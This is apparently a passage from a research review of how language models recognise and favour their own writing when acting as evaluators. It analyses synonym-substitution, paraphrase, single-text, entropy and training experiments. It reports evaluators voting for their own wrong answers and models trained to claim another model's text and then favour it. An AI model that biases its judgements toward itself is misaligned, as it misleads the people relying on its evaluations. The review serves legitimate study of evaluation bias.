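Suppose that, in the hidden-score model, an evaluator's own text leads by 0.9 points, 0.4 from wording and 0.5 from content, which gives an accuracy of 74%. Rewriting both texts in a neutral style removes the 0.4 points and lowers accuracy to 64%. If researchers rewrite only the evaluator's text, and do it so clumsily that it loses another 0.5 points, accuracy drops to 50%. They could then wrongly conclude that the evaluator had used only wording.

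### Replacing two words

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested small and large changes of wording. Their main evaluators were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered 2,086 multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 4,200 words, and wrote a short reason for each choice. An evaluator then compared its own answer with another model's and judged which was correct.

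Mahbub and Feng kept only pairs with exactly one correct answer and discarded verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the answers. They focused on pairs where the evaluator's own answer was wrong, so any vote for itself was a mistake.

They also measured recognition directly by asking the evaluator, in a separate conversation, which of the two answers it had generated. Over about 6,700 pairs, the correlation between the replies in the two conversations was 0.63. If the evaluators split evenly on both questions, their replies matched in about 82% of pairs. This shows that the two judgements largely coincide. St. Amand and colleagues published no pair-by-pair comparison of this kind.

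It doesn't show that recognition causes the preference. The two answers always select different options, so an evaluator can solve the problem again, endorse the answer that matches its result, and claim to have written it, as with the letter-counting question.

For the smaller change, Llama 3.3 70B picked two words in the evaluator's reasoning and replaced them with synonyms. It avoided common function words and words that appeared in the question. Recognition fell among the main evaluators, especially the more capable ones, and they voted for their own wrong answers less often. Mahbub and Feng published exact figures for four additional evaluators:

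| Evaluator | Correct verdicts when its own answer was wrong | Recognition accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

These effects are small, and the drop in recognition seems too small to explain all the improvement in the verdicts. If the synonyms worked only by hiding authorship, the share of correct verdicts should not rise by more than recognition falls. For Mistral Small, that share rose by 6.7 points while recognition fell by 1.2, and for Kimi K2 it rose by 3.3 while recognition fell by 1.1. The comparison is rough because the recognition figures appear to cover all pairs, not just those in which the evaluator was wrong.

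A test on programming problems supports the same conclusion. Mahbub and Feng had Qwen3-Coder rewrite programs by two Llama models in a different coding style without changing the comments, and discarded the 2% of programs whose output changed. After the rewriting, Llama 3.3 70B's share of correct verdicts rose from 23% to 55% when it compared its faulty programs with GPT-3.5's correct ones, but its recognition accuracy stayed at about 14%. The percentages imply a sample of only about 22 programs, so the result is suggestive at best.

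### Whether the synonyms made the answers worse

Lower quality in the altered answers could explain why evaluators' verdicts changed more than their recognition did, so Mahbub and Feng checked for it. They used OpenAI's o3 as a stand-in for human judges and found that the alterations had minimal effect on quality. They also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers with their altered versions, five people to each pair, and found no difference in quality. The 2,500 judgements should have been enough to detect a 53% preference for the originals, but not necessarily a smaller one.

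The study's most informative check gave the same altered answers to different evaluators. Every evaluator's verdicts changed far more when the synonyms were in its own answer than when they were in an answer by one of two other models. If the synonyms had simply made the answers worse, the verdicts should have changed about equally in both cases.

Mahbub and Feng conclude that the synonyms worked mainly by reducing recognition, but their reason for expecting the effect suggests another explanation. They borrowed the idea from DetectGPT, which detects machine-written text by making small changes and measuring how much less predictable the text becomes to a model. A model's own text consists largely of words to which it gave a high probability, so a substitution tends to make the text noticeably less predictable to that model. An evaluator may therefore trust the altered answer less because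 it seems less familiar, without identifying the author.

Mahbub and Feng also checked pairs in which the evaluator's own answer was correct, and concluded that substituting synonyms generally preserves evaluators' votes for their own correct answers. Across both kinds of pairs, accuracy rose for six of the nine evaluators and fell for three, with the largest fall, 2.8%, for DeepSeek-V3. Since DeepSeek-V3 voted for its own wrong answers less often, this fall implies that it also voted for its own correct answers less often.

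### Giving the rival the evaluator's style

In a larger change, Mahbub and Feng had the evaluator paraphrase the other model's answer so that both answers would be in the evaluator's style. They expected recognition and self-preference to fall further, but both rose. They suggest that with the differences in style gone, the evaluator chose the answer it agreed with, which they call "shared belief".

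Shared belief explains why accuracy might stay high, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy would rise. In the hidden-score example, giving the rival the evaluator's wording should remove the 0.4-point advantage that the evaluator's text gets from wording. Accuracy could still rise if wording varied so much between pairs that it obscured the difference in content. If removing that variation halved the spread of the score differences, the remaining 0.5-point advantage would give 76% accuracy, slightly above the original 74%.

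Another possibility is that the evaluators paraphrased badly. An evaluator that disagrees with a correct answer could easily make its argument less clear when restating it, and the human study did not test these paraphrases, only the synonym substitutions. Also, for an evaluator that began well below 50%, a rise towards 50% is what should happen when wording stops being a cue.

Mahbub and Feng then put each model's style in conflict with its beliefs by having it write a justification for the option the other model had chosen. The three larger evaluators were more likely to choose the rival's correct option when they had written the justification for it themselves. The two smaller ones became less accurate. The researchers take the first result as evidence that stronger models recognise and prefer their own writing. But stronger models probably also write better justifications, and a good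 argument for the right answer should persuade an evaluator whoever wrote it.

There may also have been little bias to remove in the smaller models. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the QuALITY comparison with their stand-in method. Qwen2.5 7B gave its own wrong answers 30.0% of the vote and Llama 3.1 8B gave its own 33.5%, but they gave other models' wrong answers 6.5 and 7.6 points more. Llama 4 Scout, the only one of the larger evaluators they tested, favoured its own wrong answers by 6.5 points. This fits Mahbub and Feng's finding that only the three larger models showed harmful self-preference.

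### Rewriting both answers in one style

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a third model rewrite both answers. They measured only self-preference and never asked an evaluator which answer it had written, so any conclusion about recognition is indirect.

To separate self-preference from quality, they compared each evaluator with a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, whose combined verdicts they call gold judgements. Their score is the share of comparisons the evaluator awards to its own answers, minus the share the panel awards to them. In theory, this is the average of

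σ(*δ* + *b*) − σ(*δ*),

where σ is the logistic function, *δ* is the difference in quality between the two answers and *b* is the evaluator's bias towards its own.

The correction can reverse an apparent self-preference. Qwen2.5 72B gave itself a 52.3% win rate against Llama 3.1 70B, while Llama gave it 50.0%. The panel gave it 54.5%, so by this score Qwen slightly underrated itself. The panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B.

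However, the subtraction counts every disagreement with the panel as bias, including guessing. An evaluator that guesses gives itself 50% of the vote, so if the panel gives it 10%, it scores 40 points despite having no preference. This probably explains why Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 41.7 points. When Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that the model gave its own losing answers 49.8% of the vote, almost exactly what it gave other models' losing answers.

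For the style experiment, DeepSeek-V3 left the panel and rewrote both models' answers in an "attractive" or a "humorous" style. Chen and colleagues report these scores, in percentage points:

| Evaluator | New style | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base version | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |
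| Qwen2.5 7B | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |

They conclude that a shared style reduces self-preference and the remainder may come from content. The drops for the two largest models are only about ten and four of the 500 requests. The drop for Llama 3.1 8B is much larger, but guessing could explain it. DeepSeek-V3 is a stronger writer than the base version of an 8B model and may have repaired some of its answers. If the panel's share for those answers rose from 30% to 42%, the score of an evaluator that always guessed would fall from 20 points to 8.

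Chen and colleagues checked whether the rewriting preserved meaning by plotting embeddings of one model's answers before and after it. The two sets largely overlapped. Such a plot would show a change of subject but probably not a corrected mistake. Applying the stand-in method to the rewritten answers would be a better test, because an evaluator that was guessing would treat its own answers and the stand-ins alike.

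### Paraphrasing and internal activations

Ardoin and colleagues again examined a model's internal activations in their paraphrase tests instead of asking it a question. The results therefore show what information a text carries, but not whether a model would use that information to claim authorship.

The texts were also unusual because the researchers altered Llama 3.1 8B's activations while it wrote them. At every step, they added a steering vector, a fixed set of random numbers, which slightly changed the model's word choices. They generated texts with two different vectors, had the unmodified model read the texts, and trained a classifier on its activations to identify which vector had been used.

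They then paraphrased the texts with DIPPER, a model that rewrites several sentences at a time and can reorder them. The classifier's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 89.3%. The accuracy of a simpler method, which only measures how closely the activations line up with each vector, fell from 84.6% to 77.8%. Guessing would give 50%, so both methods kept about four-fifths of their margin over chance.

Another test was to distinguish steered machine text from human text. Accuracy was lower when the researchers paraphrased both than when they paraphrased only the machine text. Their explanation is that DIPPER is itself a language model, so its paraphrase of a human text looks partly machine-written. Paraphrasing the human text too had little effect on detecting a conventional watermark, which works by favouring words from a particular list.

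These results concern a signal that the researchers planted. They did not paraphrase the ordinary news summaries from their self-recognition experiment, so a model's natural style might survive paraphrasing better or worse than the planted signal did. But the tests show that heavy paraphrasing can leave traces of the original wording, so an evaluator that still recognizes its own text after paraphrasing may still be using style.

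### Shortcut or style

A drop in accuracy is no easier to interpret. One evaluator might have learned which words it tends to use and recognise its text by them. Another might have no information about its own habits and simply choose polished wording, which its own texts happen to have. Both would do well on the original texts and fall to 50% once a paraphrase replaced the wording. Paraphrasing removes both the superficial cue and the genuine style, so the drop doesn't show which of them the evaluator was using.

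A more selective version of the two-word test could help show whether an evaluator recognizes its own answers by their vocabulary. Researchers would use a classifier to find words typical of the evaluator, then replace either two typical words or two ordinary ones with synonyms that human readers consider equally good. Both answers in each pair would have to reach the same conclusion, so that the evaluator couldn't choose the one it agreed with as its own. If the evaluator relies on vocabulary, replacing the typical words should reduce recognition more than replacing the ordinary ones.

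The researchers would also need to measure which answer the evaluator prefers. If replacing the typical words reduced its preference for its own answers as much as its claims of authorship, it might only have been choosing the wording it preferred. A drop in claims of authorship with no change in preference would be much better evidence that it can recognize its own writing.

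## Single-text tests, base models and training experiments

Trimming and paraphrasing remove part of a model's style along with the cue they target. A single-text test instead shows the evaluator one unaltered text, so it can't pick the longer or better of two. It can still judge the text against a fixed standard of length or quality. If its own summaries usually run to 80 words and other models' to 40, it would do well by claiming every summary over 60 words as its own. A greeting or a refusal is also as visible in a single text as in a pair.

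### How much evidence an evaluator needs

With only one text, an evaluator has to decide how much evidence it needs before it claims authorship. In the hidden-score model, suppose it claims every text that scores above a threshold *c*. If *X* is again the average lead of its own texts, it claims a share Φ(*X* − *c*) of them and correctly rejects a share Φ(*c*) of the others. Giving both halves equal weight,

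accuracy = ½Φ(*X* − *c*) + ½Φ(*c*).

An evaluator with a lead of 0.74 scores 70% on pairs. On single texts it scores at most 64%, with the threshold halfway between the two averages. With a threshold of 2, it labels only 10% of its own texts and 2% of the others as its own, and its accuracy drops to 54%. A model can therefore do much worse on single texts than on pairs, even if its success on pairs did not come from comparing quality.

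In Panickssery and colleagues' study of news summaries, GPT-4 had a very high threshold for claiming a summary as its own. When it was shown single summaries, its average confidence that it had written them was 0.039 for its own, 0.030 for GPT-3.5's, 0.013 for people's and 0.195 for Llama 2's, which was five times the figure for its own. Quality as judged by the human raters doesn't explain this, because they preferred GPT-4's summaries to Llama 2's.

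To compare these results with those for pairs, the researchers divided the evaluator's confidence in its own summary by the sum of its confidence in both summaries. The averages above give GPT-4 a score of 0.75 against people and 0.17 against Llama 2, though the published scores can differ because they average over individual pairs. The 0.75 would not indicate solid recognition, because GPT-4 denied writing nearly everything and was only slightly less certain when the text was its own.

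### Llama 3 8B and its base version

Ackerman and Panickssery also scored single texts by comparing confidence across texts, using the probability of "Yes" as the measure of confidence. In the hidden-score model, a lead of 0.74 gives a score of 70% at any threshold, so attribution bias does not affect the score. They trimmed all texts to equal length and tested the assistant and base versions, each on its own output.

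| Type of text | Assistant version | Base version |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights of CNN articles | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence summaries (XSUM) | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Answers about Wikipedia passages (Dolly) | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of texts (SAD) | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The published percentages and p-values are consistent with 400 comparisons per collection, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points. The assistant version scored clearly above chance on three of the four collections, and the base version did so on none.

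Length can't explain these results, but perceived quality still could. Although the model saw one text at a time, the score compares its responses to two texts. If Llama 3 8B rates its own summaries above people's, and higher perceived quality makes "Yes" slightly more probable, it will score above 50% even if it can't recognise its own writing.

The assistant version did better on trimmed pairs, at roughly 66% to 73%. Under the hidden-score model, the two formats should give the same result on this measure, so seeing the texts side by side must have helped. The comparison may have let the model contrast their styles, or just made it easier to pick the text it preferred.

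Ackerman and Panickssery argue that the base version's failure rules out familiarity as the whole explanation for the assistant version's success. If a model only had to detect whether a text resembled the human writing in its training data, it should succeed with or without assistant training. But on single texts, as on pairs, the base version could fail just because it doesn't associate "you" with machine-written text.

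The assistant version's success also depended on how the question was worded. To study the model's activations, the researchers selected 734 pairs on which it had judged both texts correctly and with high confidence. They then asked about the same texts with a prompt that offered two answers, A and B, in varied wording. The model was now right about 68% of the time, and it judged both texts correctly in only 290 pairs. These figures imply that in more than half of the pairs it gave the same verdict on both texts, claiming both or denying both.

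Ackerman and Panickssery used the 290 pairs to calculate the average difference between the model's activations for its own texts and for human ones. Adding this difference to the activations as the model answered could make it claim to have written every text, and subtracting it could make it deny having written any. To check whether they had found a general tendency to say yes, they tried the same changes on an unrelated yes-or-no question about recognising a person's name. At the layer where these changes had worked best, adding the difference had no effect on the answers and subtracting it had a modest effect.

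The model therefore seems to have an internal signal that controls claims of authorship and is largely separate from agreement. This result does not show what normally activates the signal. The researchers derived it by contrasting the model's text with human text, so it could respond to machine writing in general or to writing the model rates highly. Steering the model while it rates quality would help test the second possibility.

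### Ten models and a 90% baseline

*Know Thyself?* reports the most negative single-text results. It tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, from 20 prompts for stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then judged all 1,000 texts of each length. Length was a weak cue within each collection because all the texts had the same target length.

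Each evaluator had written only a tenth of the texts, so it could score 90% by always answering "no", and no model did better. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. Most models rarely answered "yes", and DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never did.

The 90% baseline is much harder to beat than chance. If an evaluator claims a share *h* of its own texts and a share *f* of the others, then

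accuracy = 0.1*h* + 0.9(1 − *f*).

This exceeds 90% only if *h* is more than nine times *f*. A hypothetical evaluator that labeled 45% of its own texts and 20% of the others as its own would score 76.5%, far below the baseline. If the two groups were weighted equally, as in the study by St. Amand and colleagues, the same evaluator would score 62.5%, about the same as the best single-text result in that study.

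*Know Thyself?* also reports an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's claims that were right with the share of its own texts that it claimed. All ten models scored below 30%. The hypothetical evaluator would score 28%, so this measure doesn't rule out modest recognition either. The paper shows that none of the ten models could reliably pick out its own texts from a mixed set, but the published accuracies are compatible with weak recognition masked by a strong attribution bias.

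The researchers suggest that accuracy fell on long texts because longer texts reinforced the models' existing beliefs, but the change in Gemini's score alone could account for up to 7.9 points of the 9.8-point fall in the average. The lowest score on the long texts was 11.4%, which is possible only if a model claimed to have written nearly all of them. That model must have been Gemini, the only one that mostly answered "yes" on those texts.

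In a second task, the models had to name the author of each text from a list of all ten. Their accuracy was about 10–11%, while random guessing would give 10%. Only four or five of the models ever named themselves. GPT and Claude models wrote 40% of the texts but received 94.0% of the guesses on the short texts and 97.7% on the long ones.

A model that names GPT or Claude in nearly all its guesses can rarely identify its own text unless the model belongs to one of those families. In their written reasoning, some models associate these families with advanced systems and good writing. This resembles the quality heuristic, except that the evaluator attributes good text to a famous model instead of to itself. For a GPT or Claude model, both heuristics can lead to the same answer.

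Other mistakes had little to do with style. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that it should answer "no" because claiming authorship without certainty was unwise. In another, it dismissed GPT-5 as not yet released. An evaluator that treats its own model as unreleased will not name it, however well it knows its own style. In separate questions, most models identified their own family, so this kind of ignorance can't explain all the failures.

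### Telling authors apart and knowing which is oneself

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses two tasks to separate these abilities. It tests 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In its version of Laine and colleagues' continuation task, a model continues the first 128 characters of a human text. It then sees its own continuation and the human one, attributed to Entity 1 and Entity 2.

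In the "who" task, the model picks which of two entities it is. In the "groups" task, it is given a new pair of texts and matches each to one of the entities. The groups task requires only the ability to notice a difference between the entities' writing and recognize it in the new pair, so a model can do it without any concept of itself.

Length could raise the score on groups. Suppose one author's text is longer in 83% of pairs, the figure for Llama 3 8B's continuations of texts from the same source. An evaluator could assume that whoever wrote the longer text in the example also wrote the longer text in the new pair. It would be right whenever the same author wrote the longer text in both pairs, which happens in 72% of cases (0.83² + 0.17²). Li and colleagues describe no step that equalises length.

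Another weakness of the who task is that the only alternative author is a person, so a model can pass just by detecting machine writing. Using a second language model as the other author would prevent this.

The benchmark's main results also give each model a single self-recognition score. If the two tasks count equally, a model that scores 100% on "groups" and 50% on "who" gets 75%, the same as a model that scores 75% on both, even though the first model would have shown no self-recognition. The two scores would need to stay separate for an experiment with texts of equal length to show whether a model can still identify which author it is.

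### Why shared quality can't explain the entropy results

The entropy measurements avoid several of these problems because they don't involve asking the model a question. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, each of the five assistant models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi) had its lowest entropy on its own text. A quality standard common to all five can't explain this pattern, because it would favor the same model's text every time.

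The same is true of any feature that affects all evaluators alike, including length and formatting. Entropy would then depend only on how uncertain the evaluator generally is and how predictable the author's texts are:

entropy = *a*<sub>evaluator</sub> + *t*<sub>author</sub>.

The author with the lowest *t* would give every evaluator its lowest entropy. If the author with the lowest entropy were random for each evaluator, all five evaluators would have their lowest entropy on their own text about once in 3,000 tries.

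The argument doesn't cover features that affect evaluators differently. For example, headings and openings like a model's own might be the most familiar to it, which would again raise the question of whether a known habit counts as a confound.

When the researchers told all five models to write and read as a pirate, then as a scientist, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text. The pirate instruction probably removed many of the usual greetings and layouts, though a model can have its own way of writing as a pirate.

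Assistant training seems to create the effect. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B was no less uncertain about the assistant's answers than about those of other models. The researchers also followed OLMo 3 32B, an open model with published versions from each stage of training:

- The base version showed no advantage for its own text.
- After training on written demonstrations, it had lower entropy on its own text in assistant turns, but higher entropy than on other models' text elsewhere.
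- After preference training, the advantage appeared in user turns and plain text too.
- Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened it.

Most self-recognition tests put the texts in a user message, where the entropy signal pointed the wrong way before preference training. This is consistent with the base version of Llama 3 8B failing, but it doesn't show that the assistant version succeeded by using entropy. The assistant version's claims of authorship hardly correlated with perplexity, which is closely related to entropy.

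A further experiment in *From Simulation to Enaction* suggests that a model's reports can instead rely on its internal record of the request. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and describe it, but wrote the start of its answer themselves, such as "Haggis is". The model could often report afterwards that someone else had supplied the opening. These reports largely stopped when the researchers replaced the model's record of the request with the record of a request to describe haggis, even if they made the switch only after the model had finished its answer.

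Llama had apparently compared the answer with what it had intended to write. Applying only the part of the switch along the directions that track surprise and entropy did not change its verdict, while applying the rest reproduced the full effect. So the model had an internal signal of surprise but did not use it for this verdict. In a normal self-recognition test, it could not compare the answer with its intentions, because they belong to an earlier conversation that is not in its context.

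### Training on authorship and on length

If models often fail to use the information they have, training might teach them to use it. Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries from 500 news articles, each pairing the model's own summary with one by another model or a person. They then tested the models on 500 more articles, and both exceeded 90% accuracy. A simple length rule would be unlikely to reach this accuracy against three other sources, unless all of them wrote more than the evaluator or all wrote less. Training on one news collection also improved recognition on the other.

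The models' preference for their own summaries rose almost linearly with their recognition scores. The researchers took this as evidence that recognition causes preference. To check whether training itself had distorted the scores, they trained the same models on five other tasks. Three concerned length, vowel count and the Flesch–Kincaid readability score, which is based on the length of words and sentences. In the other two, the models learned to always answer "1" or to answer at random.

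The control models fell on the same line. The last two were almost certain to, because both score near 0.5 on each question once the order is swapped. The length task is more informative. When it pushed GPT-3.5's recognition score on CNN far below chance, the preference score fell too, as it would if the model now picked the longer text whatever the question. The two scores can therefore move together because of a rule unrelated to authorship.

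The untrained models provide more evidence against the causal claim. For each pair of summaries, the researchers compared an evaluator's confidence that it had written its own summary with its confidence that this summary was better. On XSUM, Llama 2's two sets of answers had a rank correlation of 0.73 (Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1), although its recognition score was only 0.51. Llama 2 tended to claim the summaries it preferred but could barely identify its own, so preference, or some cue that influenced both answers, must have produced the correlation.

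Panickssery and colleagues tried to rule out the reverse explanation, that models recognise their summaries because these are better. They asked evaluators to compare summaries from the trained and original models. After excluding some runs that produced degenerate text, they found an average preference of 0.46 for the trained models' summaries, so training had not improved them. But this comparison barely tests the quality heuristic, because an evaluator could use quality to choose between texts even if training had not made it a better writer.

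The effect of authorship labels is better evidence for their view. When the researchers labelled the XSUM summaries with their sources and then reversed the labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred whichever summary carried its own name. Being told that a text is its own can evidently make a model favour it. The labels had no clear effect on preferences between the CNN summaries or on Llama 2's preferences.

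### How far trained recognition transfers

St. Amand and colleagues trained three newer models with far fewer examples, 100 per kind of task, and kept a fifth of them for validation. They trained each model against a single rival. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, on formats or tasks that the training had not covered. The researchers trained the models on miscellaneous requests for the first six rows and on user-turn pairs from other kinds of task for the last four.

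| Tested on | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 3.0 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, user-turn pairs | +7 | +2 | +56 |
| Recognition, user-turn single texts | +13 | −5 | +20 |
| Recognition, assistant-turn pairs | +7 | +7 | +50 |
| Recognition, assistant-turn single texts | +4 | 0 | +13 |
| Preference for own text, pairs | +31 | +5 | +47 |
| Preference for own text, single texts | +17 | +12 | +5 |
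| WikiHow summaries | +32 | +7 | −17 |
| Programming problems | 0 | −11 | +33 |
| Safety questions | +54 | +22 | −28 |
| Miscellaneous requests | +15 | +30 | +18 |

Most of the changes are positive, and the researchers conclude that the models learned general features of their text, not shortcuts tied to one format. But some shortcuts work across formats. If GPT-OSS usually writes more than its rival, the rule "the longer answer is mine" will work in both user and assistant turns. The study did not control for length, and with only one rival in training, a model could use any consistent difference between the two models' text to recognize its own.

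Qwen got worse on summaries and safety questions after training, so it seems more likely to have learned a rule such as picking the longer answer than to have learned its own style. A model that had learned its own style might not improve on a new kind of task, but it should seldom get much worse. Picking the longer answer would lower its score wherever its own answers were shorter. Overfitting could also explain the drop, since the models trained on the same small set of examples 20 times.

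Qwen's largest gain was 56 points, on user-turn pairs, so its accuracy before training was at most 44%. The untrained model therefore tended to choose the other model's answers. Some of its improvement may have come from reversing this preference, which takes much less learning than identifying the features of its own writing.

### Training a model to claim another's text

All three models came to prefer their own text more, although the training questions were only about authorship. To test whether this affects a real evaluation, St. Amand and colleagues had the trained models rank answers in AlpacaEval. After training on user-turn pairs of miscellaneous requests, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions.

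They then trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen 3.0 30B's text as its own, and Qwen to claim text by GPT-OSS 120B. Each model's preferences followed its new identity, which they reasoned should not happen if training only sharpened a model's sense of style. GPT-OSS 20B moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 places, more than it had moved its own after ordinary training, and Qwen moved GPT-OSS 120B's up by 0.33.

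This shows that training can make a model prefer almost any author's text, but not that a belief about authorship causes the preference. The recognition and preference prompts are nearly identical, and both require a choice between two answers. A model that has learned to choose one author's style may keep choosing it when the question changes, as GPT-3.5 seems to have done with length. Researchers could test this by training a model to pick a rival's text under a prompt that doesn't ask what the model itself wrote, such as "Which response comes from author B?" If preference for the rival rose as much as it did after recognition training, the belief "I wrote this" would not be needed to produce the effect.

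The false identities transferred well to other kinds of task. On safety questions, Qwen's rate of claiming GPT-OSS 120B's answers rose by 95 percentage points, so it must have started at 5% or lower. Qwen could already tell those answers from the alternatives almost perfectly, possibly because GPT-OSS 120B refuses so many of the questions, so training mainly had to change which answers it claimed.

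High accuracy after training shows that the texts contain usable information about their authors and that a model can learn to report it from a few examples. It doesn't show that the untrained model was using that information or could identify its own style. A model with no prior self-knowledge could learn the answer from the examples, just as GPT-OSS 20B learned a false answer.

The speed of learning could show whether a model already has some knowledge of its own style. Researchers would train some copies of the model to claim its own text and others to claim another model's text. They would match the copies' starting accuracy and choose the other model so that both models' texts were equally easy to tell from those of the same set of rivals. With such knowledge, the model should need fewer examples to learn the true identity than the false one. The existing runs can't settle this, because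 their starting accuracy and rivals differ.
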